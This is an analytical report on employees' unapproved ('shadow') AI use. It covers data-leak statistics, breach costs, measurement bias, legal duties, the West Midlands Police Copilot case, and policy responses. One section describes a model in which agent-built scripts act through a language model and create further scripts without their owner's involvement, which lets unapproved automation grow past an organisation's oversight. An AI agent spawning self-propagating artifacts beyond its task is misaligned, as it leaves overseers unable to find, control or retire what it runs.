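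ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* (2026) reports a lower figure from the security company Netskope, that 47% of generative AI users use personal accounts. It also reports that the average organisation had 223 incidents a month in which users sent sensitive data to AI apps, and that the number reached 2,100 in the top quarter. The 223 is probably a median, because if every organisation in the top quarter had at least 2,100 incidents, the mean across all organisations would be at least 525. If so, a typical organisation has about ten incidents every working day. Regulated data, such as personal, financial or health records, made up 54% of the violations.

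These counts are consistent with the Cybernews survey, in which three-quarters of employees who used unapproved AI tools said they had shared possibly sensitive information, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Serious consequences seem to be much rarer than submissions of data to AI tools, although they are harder to see. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found unapproved AI use at 26 of 27 Australian infrastructure operators but observed no major incident. If those 26 were a random sample of operators with unapproved use, the result would be compatible with major incidents at up to about 11% of such operators. The true limit is higher because managers could report only incidents they knew about.

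### What IBM's cost figures can show

IBM's annual study is the usual source for the claim that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive. The 2026 edition, which the Ponemon Institute conducted and IBM sponsored, covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Because all of them had breaches, the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

Shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, up from 20% the year before, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Just under half of these incidents involved data loss or compromise, so the 43% figure is not the share of organisations where employees' chatbots leaked data. More than one in five organisations with such an incident reported paying a fine.

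The rise is too large to be chance, but it may not mean that leaks doubled. More people were using AI, and companies that start looking for shadow AI will find more of it when they investigate a breach. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that over two-thirds of the organisations had no governance processes to limit shadow AI.

Baker Donelson, a US law firm, puts the cost of shadow AI incidents at $5.39 million "versus" $4.63 million. The lower figure is almost certainly the 2025 cost of breaches with shadow AI, not the cost of breaches without it. The average for all breaches that year was $4.44 million, and ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports that shadow AI added an average of $200,000. Together, these come to about $4.63 million.

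The average breach in the 2026 study cost $4.99 million. If the 43% is a share of all the breaches in that average, the cost of the others was:

(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) / 0.57 = $4.69 million

Breaches involving shadow AI cost an estimated $700,000 more than other breaches. The same calculation for 2025 gives a difference of about $240,000. The difference seems to have grown, though a change in the definition of a shadow AI incident could also explain the increase.

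The better-known figure of $670,000 comes from a different comparison. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that one in five organisations had a breach involving shadow AI, and that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a high level of shadow AI than at those with little or none. The Journal of Accountancy instead describes the figure as the difference in cost between breaches caused by shadow AI and those caused by approved AI. That would suggest that moving employees to an approved tool saves $670,000 per breach, which IBM didn't measure.

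Nor does the $670,000 show what shadow AI itself cost, because the two groups of organisations may differ in other ways. Location alone could account for the whole amount. In 2025 the average breach cost $10.2 million in the United States. Suppose that breaches elsewhere cost $3.8 million and that shadow AI had no effect on cost anywhere. If US organisations made up 5% of the group with little shadow AI and 16% of the group with a lot, the second group's average would be higher by:

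(0.16 − 0.05) × ($10.2 million − $3.8 million) = $704,000

The shares are invented, but a similar imbalance in size, industry or general quality of security would also create a difference. An organisation that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may be equally careless about old passwords and unpatched servers. Causation could even run the other way, because an expensive breach gets a thorough investigation, which is more likely to uncover shadow AI.

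Some of the difference is probably a real effect, though. In the 2026 study, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. An upload to a personal account can easily cause this kind of delay. In New South Wales, the authority had to hire forensic specialists and wait for a contractor to hand over the right files. With an enterprise account, the authority could have looked up the file itself if someone had turned on logging.

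## How hidden behaviour distorts the employer's picture

An employer that can't look up a particular upload will also struggle to tell how much its staff use AI, how much of that use is risky, and whether the assistant it pays for is any good. It usually has to rely on logs, licence counts and what managers tell it. Employees often have reasons for what they hide, so the AI use missing from these records may be quite different from the use in them. If so, the employer can't correct its figures simply by scaling them up.

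### One firm's records, counted three ways

This example uses invented figures to show how much the answers can differ. A firm has 1,000 employees, and 600 of them each use AI for ten tasks a week. Of those 600, 300 use only approved tools, 150 use only unapproved ones, and 150 do half their tasks with each. The firm logs only the tasks done with approved tools. Suppose 4% of the logged tasks and 12% of the unlogged ones involve sensitive data, such as a client's accounts.

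The firm's coverage, meaning the share of real use in its records, depends on what it counts:

| Counted by | In the records | Real total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 450 | 600 | 75% |
| Tasks per week | 3,750 | 6,000 | 62.5% |
| Sensitive tasks per week | 150 | 420 | 36% |

Measuring coverage by the number of people makes oversight look most complete, because a person counts as covered after a single logged task. The 150 employees who split their work between approved and unapproved tools all appear in the logs, even though half of their AI use is unlogged.

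A careful security manager who realises that the logs are incomplete could run an anonymous survey, learn that staff do about 6,000 AI tasks a week, and apply the logs' 4% rate to all of them. That gives 240 sensitive tasks, which is more than 150 but still 180 below the true figure.

### When hidden tasks differ from visible ones

The size of her error depends on two things, how much is missing and how different it is:

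error in the estimated rate = (1 − c) × (h − v)

Here c is coverage by tasks, h is the share of hidden tasks that are sensitive, and v is the share of visible tasks that are sensitive. In the example, the error is 0.375 × 0.08 = 0.03, or 180 tasks out of 6,000.

If h and v were equal, her estimate would be exactly right even though more than a third of the tasks were missing. If employees saved their sensitive work for the approved tool, so that only 1% of hidden tasks were sensitive, the real total would be about 173 and her estimate of 240 would be too high. Hidden use therefore distorts an employer's estimates most when it differs most from visible use.

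Better monitoring can even make the estimate worse. Suppose the firm starts logging a popular translation website and captures another 1,050 tasks a week, all harmless. The share of tasks logged rises from 62.5% to 80%. But only 3.1% of logged tasks are now sensitive, so the manager's projection of sensitive tasks falls from 240 to about 188, while the real number is still 420. She could honestly report that visibility had improved and risk had fallen, although the risk had not changed.

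There is little evidence on whether hidden tasks are more sensitive. Most users of unapproved AI in the Cybernews survey said they had shared possibly sensitive data, but the survey has no comparable figure for approved tools. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed Australian managers, who described staff putting engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and internal surveys into public chatbots. One manager also said the organisation had locked down its most sensitive systems and had only a few well-trained people running them, which would keep some of the most dangerous material out of chatbots.

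How hidden AI use distorts an employer's picture probably depends on why people hide it. If an analyst uses whichever tool is most convenient, her hidden tasks will be much like her visible ones. If she hides the work that justifies her salary because she fears being replaced, the hidden tasks are likely to involve client data and difficult judgements. Her employer's log of AI use would then contain mostly translations and polite emails. A manager could conclude from it that AI poses little risk and, to her benefit, that it can't do much of her job.

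### False evidence about whether AI helps

Employees who inflate their use distort the figures in the other direction. If 60 of the firm's 400 non-users each start running ten pointless tasks a week through the approved assistant, a modest version of the tokenmaxxing at Meta and Amazon, the log will contain 4,350 tasks, of which 600, or 14%, are not real work. That total is closer to the 6,000 tasks in the survey, so the log looks more complete than it is. The padding also lowers the share of logged tasks that are sensitive, so the manager's projection drops to 207.

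These errors can lead a firm to underestimate what AI is worth. Suppose AI saves each real user four hours a week, whichever tool they use. Before the padding starts, the firm compares its 450 logged users with the 550 employees who seem not to use AI. But 150 of those 550 are secretly using it and saving just as much time, so the comparison group saves an average of 1.1 hours rather than zero, and the firm measures a benefit of only 2.9 hours. Once the 60 padders, who save no time, join the logged users, the measured benefit falls to 2.3 hours. The firm might cancel a tool that saves its users four hours a week because it appears to save little more than half that.

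Sabotage corrupts this kind of judgement more directly, because it changes the results themselves. Imagine that the firm pilots a new assistant with 50 employees, who each try it on 20 tasks, and plans to buy it if at least 88% of the answers are acceptable. The tool's real rate is 90%. Three of the employees leave important data out of their prompts, and half of their answers fail. The pilot then gives

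(47 × 20 × 0.90 + 3 × 20 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 87.6%

and the firm rejects a tool that should have passed. Three people out of 50 is 6%, which is within the plausible range for deliberate sabotage among office employees who already use AI. A pilot ten times as large wouldn't help if the same share of people sabotaged it, since a bigger sample reduces chance errors and leaves this one untouched.

A small group of saboteurs can change only a close decision. If the tool's real rate were 97%, the same three people would lower the measured rate to about 94%, and the firm would still buy it. Employees who pretend to use a tool while working by hand can cause the opposite mistake, because the firm credits the tool with their work.

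### Tools that make more tools

So far the amount of hidden use has stayed fixed. Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make it grow by itself, because they leave behind "artifacts" (scripts, scheduled automations, software packages and connections to other services). For example, an analyst who has an unapproved agent build her a weekly report may end up with a script that runs every Monday, which IT hasn't approved either. If that script calls a language model and can write further scripts, it may create more of them without her involvement.

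Older shadow IT has a natural ceiling in their model. Employees acquire unapproved tools at some rate, the organisation finds some and people abandon others, and eventually the two balance. For agents, they add a term for artifacts that create artifacts:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees creates ρ artifacts a month. A share δ of the existing artifacts goes out of use each month, either because someone finds them and phases them out or because people abandon them. A share φ of the artifacts is agentic, meaning they can act through a model themselves, and each of these creates σ new artifacts a month.

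The threshold is

σφ > δ

If artifacts reproduce faster than the organisation retires them (σφ > δ), the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents. If they reproduce more slowly than that, the total levels off at ρ/(δ − σφ) artifacts for each employee who uses an unapproved agent.

In Canale and Soulis's numerical example, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10, which would be the case, for instance, if one artifact in five were agentic and each of those made a new one every two months. An organisation that retires 5% of artifacts a month is above the threshold, and reproduction alone doubles the total in about 14 months. If it retires 15%, the total levels off at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee. That is still ten times the level in their version without agents, so an organisation could avoid runaway growth and still have far more unapproved software than before.

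The result of 10 artifacts per employee assumes that every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent. If only one in five did, the result would be 2. The model is also very sensitive near the threshold. With a retirement rate of 11% instead of 15%, the total would level off at 50 per employee, so a firm would need to know its own rates very precisely to make a useful prediction.

Nobody knows those rates. Canale and Soulis chose their values to illustrate the possible patterns. They know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. Their best evidence is that tools which change something, rather than just read it, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between late 2024 and early 2026. This means that agents are doing more, but it doesn't show that their artifacts reproduce. Real growth would also slow as employees ran out of attention, computing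 budget and useful things to automate.

Still, the model shows a problem that a one-off inventory wouldn't reveal. Suppose a firm has 1,000 artifacts and has listed 500. If the unlisted half doubled and the list stayed the same, coverage would fall from 50% to 33%, even if no employee decided to hide anything. An organisation can't deliberately retire an artifact it hasn't found, so poor coverage also keeps δ low. Some artifacts are abandoned instead, but an abandoned script may keep running with its owner's access rights long after she has forgotten about it.

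### Risk registers and incident reports

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong, with estimates of how likely and serious each one is. The example firm would count 7,800 sensitive AI tasks a year from its logs, while the real number is 21,840. If one such task in 10,000 led to a serious incident, the firm's register would show about 0.8 expected incidents a year instead of 2.2. The real difference in risk is probably larger, since the firm can do less to contain a leak from an account it doesn't control.

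Reports of past incidents are supposed to correct such estimates, but they also miss hidden behaviour. When asked, Dorset Police, a force in the south of England, said that no officers or staff had faced disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI at work between January 2023 and May 2026. That may reflect good behaviour, but the record could also be clean if misuse had occurred. If there had been 20 cases, each with a 5% chance of being noticed and ending in formal proceedings, the chance of a clean record would still be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

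Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that operators of essential services took comfort from records of this kind. Managers called the incidents they knew of benign, and one said that the organisation had "not seen enough risk yet to pull that trigger", meaning drastic enforcement or a blanket ban. The researchers call this risk normalisation. People come to accept small rule breaches because they cause no visible harm, and the organisation takes on the risk without ever formally deciding to. Where AI use is unlogged, this reasoning is somewhat circular, because the lack of known harm is partly a result of not looking.

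The managers could still be right that the harm is small. Most of the use they described was drafting, summarising and looking things up, and much of it surely did no damage. But some took a narrow view of harm, judging a leak mainly by whether it contained customer or personal data. By that test, leaking an engineering drawing of a pumping station is nearly harmless, although the drawing would probably be more useful than a customer list to someone planning to attack the water supply.

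### Audits and assurance in critical infrastructure

Water, energy and communications companies must avoid accidents and also give regulators evidence that they are in control. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which covers 11 sectors, requires operators to register assets and report cyber incidents. Those responsible for certain assets must also run a risk management programme that includes their suppliers and staff. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that such rules assume an operator can identify its systems, observe what they do and reconstruct events afterwards.

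Unapproved AI weakens each of these assumptions, and the researchers call the gradual result "assurance erosion". For example, an engineer might ask a public chatbot to summarise maintenance reports and copy the summary into a safety assessment. The chatbot's provider wouldn't be on the operator's list of suppliers. If the summary omitted a cracked valve, an investigator would find the assessment, the engineer's name and an approval, but no sign that a chatbot had written the summary. One of the managers in the study had used unapproved AI to prepare a technical report, so such documents don't necessarily come from junior employees who don't know the rules.

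A larger audit wouldn't necessarily find the problem. An auditor who draws 100 AI tasks at random from the example firm's original log would expect to find 4 sensitive ones. If she could draw from all the firm's AI tasks, including hidden ones, she would expect 7. She cannot draw a hidden task from the log, however many she checks. To find one, she would have to start elsewhere, for instance with finished documents, and ask how people produced them.

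It is unknown how often assurance has failed in this way. The researchers spoke to operators, not to auditors or regulators, and inferred some of the risks from gaps in controls. Ordinary office work has similar gaps, since nobody records every web search or conversation that influenced a report. A chatbot differs mainly in degree, because it can write the whole assessment, including the reasons for its conclusions. An engineer who only skims the text may later be unable to explain it.

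### Legal duties to protect data and oversee AI

An employer can break a law through AI use that it doesn't know about, as the Victorian child protection department did. Canale and Soulis note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to know which outside companies process personal data for it. If a customer asks the analyst's firm who has received her data, the firm will answer from its records, which omit the chatbot provider. The reply will be false even if everyone who prepared it is honest. The firm also can't assess or report a breach before somebody discovers it.

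The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what an AI system is used for. The strictest duties for employers apply to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and deciding on promotions or dismissals. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor how the system works and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

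Those duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, moving the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machines, is delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, accordingly says that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, stresses that they rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. Canale and Soulis also mention that organisations using AI should support their staff's AI literacy, a milder duty that reaches well beyond high-risk systems.

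Most hidden use, such as the analyst's summary, falls outside the high-risk rules. But suppose a recruiter at her firm pastes 40 CVs into his own chatbot and asks it to rank them. From December 2027, that would probably be a high-risk use with no assigned overseer, and the only log would be in his private account. The firm might tell a regulator in good faith that it doesn't use AI in hiring.

The firm's legal responsibility for the ranking is debatable. The Act places these duties on whoever uses a system "under its authority", and the firm could say that it never authorised this use. A regulator might answer that the recruiter was doing the firm's work and that the firm acted on the result. The duty to keep logs covers only logs that the organisation controls, so the firm might not be in breach of it, but that would not help a rejected applicant find out why she didn't get an interview.

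### How a police chief misinformed Parliament

In January 2026 the chief constable of Britain's West Midlands Police had to correct what he had told Members of Parliament, because he hadn't known that his own force had used AI. In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at large events, had relied mainly on the force when it decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv shouldn't attend a football match at Aston Villa. When the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, the police gave it a written report that mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

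The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how the chief constable, Craig Guildford, explained the error to its MPs. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force didn't use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to say that the source was Microsoft Copilot.

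By then, official inspectors had heard two incompatible accounts. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that Guildford had told the inspectors, too, that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them clearly that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford later said he learned the truth while the force was responding to the inspection. The inspectors, who could question several people separately, got an answer that hadn't reached the top of the organisation.

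The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody initially told Guildford about it. It concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled MPs. But it understood that someone had disclosed the AI use within the force by 6 January, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out before he testified again. Hidden use therefore explains his first wrong answer fairly well, but much of the second is explained by poor communication and a failure to ask.

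The force also had a document that should have made anyone hesitate before saying it didn't use AI. The Jewish Chronicle found minutes of a meeting at which an official said the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. The force planned to give Copilot to office-based support staff. It evidently knew about the tool but hadn't authorised this particular use.

An invented fact could spread far because it looked like all the others. Cooke found that some of the information in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing the report. Readers of the finished report could not tell which sentences came from Dutch police, which from an official document and which from Copilot.

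AI was only one cause of the bad advice. The fictitious match appeared in the report after the group had first decided on the ban, so it can't have influenced that decision. However, the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. The committee says a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained some information from an AI search. Cooke says confirmation bias led the force to exaggerate the fans' behaviour. Biased officers would have been less likely to check a false claim that supported their view, whether it came from a person or a model.

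Poor record keeping made it harder to separate human errors from AI errors. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, and the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had told him. The force's report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". It looks like an ordinary human mistake, but the force presented it as confidently as the match against West Ham, which was also false.

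Guildford retired in January, and his temporary successor suspended Copilot across the force, according to The Jewish Chronicle. In August the IOPC (2026), which investigates police conduct, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. None of these accounts explains why the staff member used Copilot or why senior officers heard about it so late, so the case is not evidence for or against fear of replacement as an explanation.

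## Bans, surveillance, approved alternatives and job assurances

West Midlands Police suspended Copilot after the scandal over the invented football match, and Samsung banned generative AI after its source code leaked. Employers can announce a ban quickly, but it only restricts access to the tool. It doesn't speed up the slow company assistant that led an analyst to open her own chatbot, and if she was hiding her AI use because she feared for her job, it gives her another reason to hide it.

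### Bans and the ways around them

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) model employees' use of personal AI accounts for work and conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. Canale and Soulis cite this result to argue that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem.

The model ranks employers on five levels, from a bare ban at level 1 to full technical control at level 5. One of its measures is the share of the protection in standard AI risk frameworks that an employer can't enforce when staff use their own accounts:

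gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × s)

Here s is the share of seven families of technical control that the employer uses, such as data-loss prevention and gateways that block websites. The gap is 0.08 at level 5, where s is 1, and 0.77 at level 1, where s is 0. The baseline is also 0.77. Prohibition leaves the gap at the baseline by definition, because the model treats a ban as a written rule with no technical controls to enforce it. Under the same formula, an employer that enforced its ban with a gateway blocking AI sites would have a gap of 0.67, and adding data-loss prevention would reduce it to 0.57.

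Bello and Hastings say that the model is directional rather than empirical and that it rests partly on their own assumptions. The formula doesn't account for employees who switch to their phones, so it can't show how often a ban leads employees to hide their AI use.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT across the country on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google search interest in VPNs (services that can make a user appear to be abroad) was 52 points higher in Italy than expected, on a 100-point scale. Over the working week, it averaged about 21 points higher. The number of people using bridges, hidden entry points to the Tor anonymity network, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

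Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians were about half as likely as expected to release software in the first two business days, and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the developers lost time finding a way round the ban. But the developers' total activity didn't fall detectably, and those with no listed organisation showed no effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) later estimated a smaller loss, 8.7% of productivity in the first week. GitHub Copilot stayed available, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out, so some developers may have recovered by switching tools.

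This is good evidence that some people look for a way around a ban within a day, but it doesn't show how many found one or how many stopped using ChatGPT. An employer's ban also works differently from a national one. An employee may be unable to install a VPN on a company laptop, but she can get around the block by using her phone. She also risks her job if she is caught, which presumably deters some people.

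Nirschl, Glas and colleagues argue in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) that blocking ChatGPT is ineffective because employees will turn to alternatives. In their survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, the type of workplace policy made little difference to how people used it. But because the survey covered only users, it missed anyone who had obeyed a ban and stopped.

Bans may also make recruitment harder. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, the interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some participants whose employers allowed AI said they wouldn't work for a company that didn't use it.

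### Strict limits for highly sensitive data

Even if some employees evade a ban, it can still reduce harm. Suppose a firm's staff upload client data to public chatbots 100 times a month, and the firm notices half of the uploads in time to limit the damage. Count the damage from a noticed upload as 1 and from an unnoticed one as 3. The monthly total is

50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200

If the firm then bans chatbots and every remaining upload goes unnoticed, the ban reduces the damage as long as fewer than 67 uploads a month remain, which means it has to prevent about a third of uploads.

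With some data, the harm happens as soon as it is uploaded, so noticing the upload barely helps. A ban that prevents even a few such uploads therefore reduces the damage, although the rest may go unnoticed. Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case, *Heppner*, in which a US court ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't cover the case strategy a defendant had entered into a consumer AI assistant. They also point out that consumer AI tools generally don't come with the contract that US health privacy law requires of suppliers handling patient records. A nurse who pastes in a patient's notes can break that law even if nobody reads them.

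Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite Australian evidence that staff routinely share highly sensitive data with public AI tools, and that the risk is higher in regulated sectors.

Restricting access to data may work better than restricting AI tools. At a US community bank in 2026, an employee used a personal device and account to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. According to Bello and Hastings, the bank reported the incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's network wouldn't stop an upload from a personal device, but tighter access might keep customer records off that device.

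### Surveillance and how employees respond to it

An employer that can't prevent unapproved AI use can try to monitor it. Surveillance makes this use harder to hide and may reveal a leak early enough to contain it, but it doesn't remove any of the reasons employees have for hiding it. Suppose staff do 600 unapproved AI tasks a week on company laptops, and new software could detect 70% of them, or 420. If employees respond by moving half of the tasks to their phones, the software detects only 210. The firm still knows more than before, but its data-loss prevention no longer covers the tasks that moved.

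Monitoring may also make people behave worse. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for example by cheating on a test, stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. Thiel and colleagues think people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. If monitoring AI use has the same effect, an employer that searches for unapproved chatbots could end up with more slow or careless work, which would not show up in any AI log.

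There is a real risk that surveillance increases misconduct, but its size is uncertain. Thiel told BRINK News that monitoring and misconduct were strongly correlated, but this could be partly because employers watch troublesome staff more closely. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites another study in which electronic surveillance was associated with stronger intentions to misbehave, but people don't always act on their intentions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also suggests that clear rules about monitoring might reduce employees' resentment of it.

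Research on AI managers is mixed too. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes earlier experiments as contradictory and says many tested reactions to the idea of an AI manager rather than to a real one.

Employers may want a language model to assess records when they collect more than their managers can read. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested how people respond to being judged by AI. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. About half learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest learned that a person would.

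People with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time, but their captions were worse than others of the same length. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. Automated assessment could therefore encourage the behaviour an employer hopes to catch. The evidence is indirect, because Almog and colleagues inferred tool use mainly from pasted text, and nobody had forbidden the tools. By contrast, freelancers in Almog's experiment relied on AI less when a human evaluator, an HR specialist, could see that they were relying on it.

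European law limits this kind of monitoring. Canale and Soulis explain that under the GDPR, an employer would typically justify it by a legitimate interest in securing its systems. The employer usually can't rely on employees' consent, because they are rarely free to refuse. It must tell staff what it collects and collect only what it needs. Even software that records only the names of AI tools can build a timeline of somebody's AI use, so Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that hourly checks of every laptop require a formal assessment of the effect on people's rights.

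French law also prohibits an employer from collecting personal information about an employee with a device it hasn't told her about beforehand. An employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council, which represents the staff, before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Consultation may delay a rollout, but it gives the employer a chance to hear what staff think managers will do with the logs.

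### Notices that employees must acknowledge

When Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector finds an agent on a laptop, it requires the user to acknowledge a notice about the company's AI policy and approved tools. It records which version the user acknowledged and repeats the notice for as long as the agent remains. By contrast, according to Microsoft's guidance for its own discovery software, "end users are not notified or affected".

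A notice can inform employees who don't know the rules on AI use, and many respondents to WalkMe's survey didn't. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking AI tools pushes people towards personal devices, where the employer loses even the partial view it had of their use.

Canale and Soulis haven't tested the notice on real staff, and it could easily become a nuisance. In the version they evaluated, an employee with an approved tool would see the notice after every hourly scan, or about eight times in a working day, and would probably soon click without reading it. They recognise this problem and suggest showing the notice less often once someone has acknowledged it.

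An employee who knows the rules and is hiding her agent from her manager mainly learns from the notice that the firm can see the agent. She might remove it or move it to a computer the firm doesn't manage.

### Approved tools, training and amnesties

Approved tools are aimed at employees who use unapproved AI because it is convenient. An analyst who relies on her own chatbot needs an approved tool that does her work as well and opens as quickly. Good measurements of whether such tools reduce unapproved use are hard to find. A convincing study would count unapproved use before and after an employer introduced a tool, and compare the change with that in teams still waiting for it. Suppose unapproved use fell from 40% to 22% in teams with the tool and from 40% to 35% in teams without it. A vendor could advertise the full 18-point fall, although the tool would account for only 13 points, since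 use fell by 5 points without it.

Gartner's survey showed that supplying an approved tool doesn't end the use of others. This doesn't prove that the approved tool failed, since the same people might have used personal tools for many more tasks without it.

Training is meant to reduce ignorance, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the survey by Nirschl and colleagues, respondents correctly judged only 36% of statements about how ChatGPT handles data, and 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI would always anonymise their personal information. People whose employers had an AI policy knew slightly more, but having a policy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in knowledge. Most of these policies restricted use, and only 12 of the 103 people with a policy said their employer required training or something similar. The survey is therefore better evidence that rules teach people little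 than that training doesn't work.

Trained employees in the University of Melbourne study reported more misuse, though the training may not have caused it. A course that corrects a specific mistake, such as the belief about anonymisation, might still change what people paste into a chatbot, even if it doesn't change which chatbot they use.

An amnesty aims to reduce fear of punishment by promising not to discipline anyone who reports their unapproved tools by a certain date. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how well this works for AI. Whether people come forward probably depends on what they expect to happen to the tools they report, and older research on shadow IT is useful here. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) studied 27 systems that staff at German and Swiss organisations had set up without approval and that later became known.

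| What happened to the system | Number | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Phased out with no replacement | 4 | Small, with technical and staffing problems; the task mattered little |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Small, with similar problems; the organisation still needed the task done |
| Taken over by the IT department | 4 | Worked well; many users; strict IT policy |
| Kept by the department that built it | 8 | Worked well; relaxed IT policy; little trust between the department and IT |

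Twelve of the 27 systems stayed in use, and only four went out of use without being replaced. An employer could truthfully tell its staff that they won't necessarily lose a useful tool by reporting it.

How the organisation treated the system's creator also mattered. At one IT services company, an employee had built a planning database that nobody else could maintain, and its unreliable data had caused serious planning failures or near-failures. The company replaced the database but involved him in the new system instead of treating him as a culprit, and he willingly shared what he knew. Elsewhere, the replacement amounted to a hostile takeover, and the distrust remained.

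Fürstenau and colleagues conclude that people need to trust the IT department before they will accept a replacement. Their cases support a weaker claim, because five of the nine replacements that fitted their main patterns happened without such trust. Trust may matter more for whether the system's creator helps. The evidence comes mostly from interviews in 2015 and 2016, usually with one person per system, and doesn't show whether treating one employee well encourages others to come forward. It is probably more relevant to scripts and agents that employees have built than to chatbot accounts, which a firm has little reason to take over.

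An amnesty can also backfire on employees who come forward. A manager might officially forgive the breach but still hold it against the employee at her next review. An analyst who discloses that a script now writes her weekly report also shows the firm which part of her job it can automate, and a promise not to punish her for breaking the rules does not protect her job.

### Job assurances and a say in how AI is used

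To address fear of replacement, an employer has to offer a job assurance that employees believe. In the earlier example, the analyst would gain $1,000 a year by revealing her AI use, after allowing $1,000 for extra work, but losing her job would cost her $50,000. If she thinks speaking up makes job loss five percentage points more likely, her expected loss is $2,500. If the firm promises that AI won't lead to layoffs and she half believes it, the expected loss falls to $1,250, which still exceeds her gain, so she keeps quiet. If the firm also convinces her that it won't fill the time she saves with extra work, her gain rises to $2,000 and speaking up makes sense.

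Some recent collective agreements promise to protect jobs from AI. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, listed in the American Federation of Teachers' guide to AI (AFT, 2026), bars the university from laying off union-represented staff, or reducing the level of their appointments, "as a direct result" of using generative AI. A contract covering seven people at a bookshop in Washington, DC, says AI may enhance employees' work but can't replace or displace them, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.

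Unions have also won limits on surveillance, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. However, the institute published this brief with a union body and campaigns for stronger bargaining rights.

A written agreement is more credible than a speech by a chief executive, because a union can usually enforce it. But the phrase "direct result" leaves room for dispute, since a university could cut a post for budget reasons after AI had made the post less necessary. A ban on layoffs also doesn't stop an employer from holding down pay or leaving vacancies unfilled, and an analyst who fears those outcomes would still have a reason to hide their AI use.

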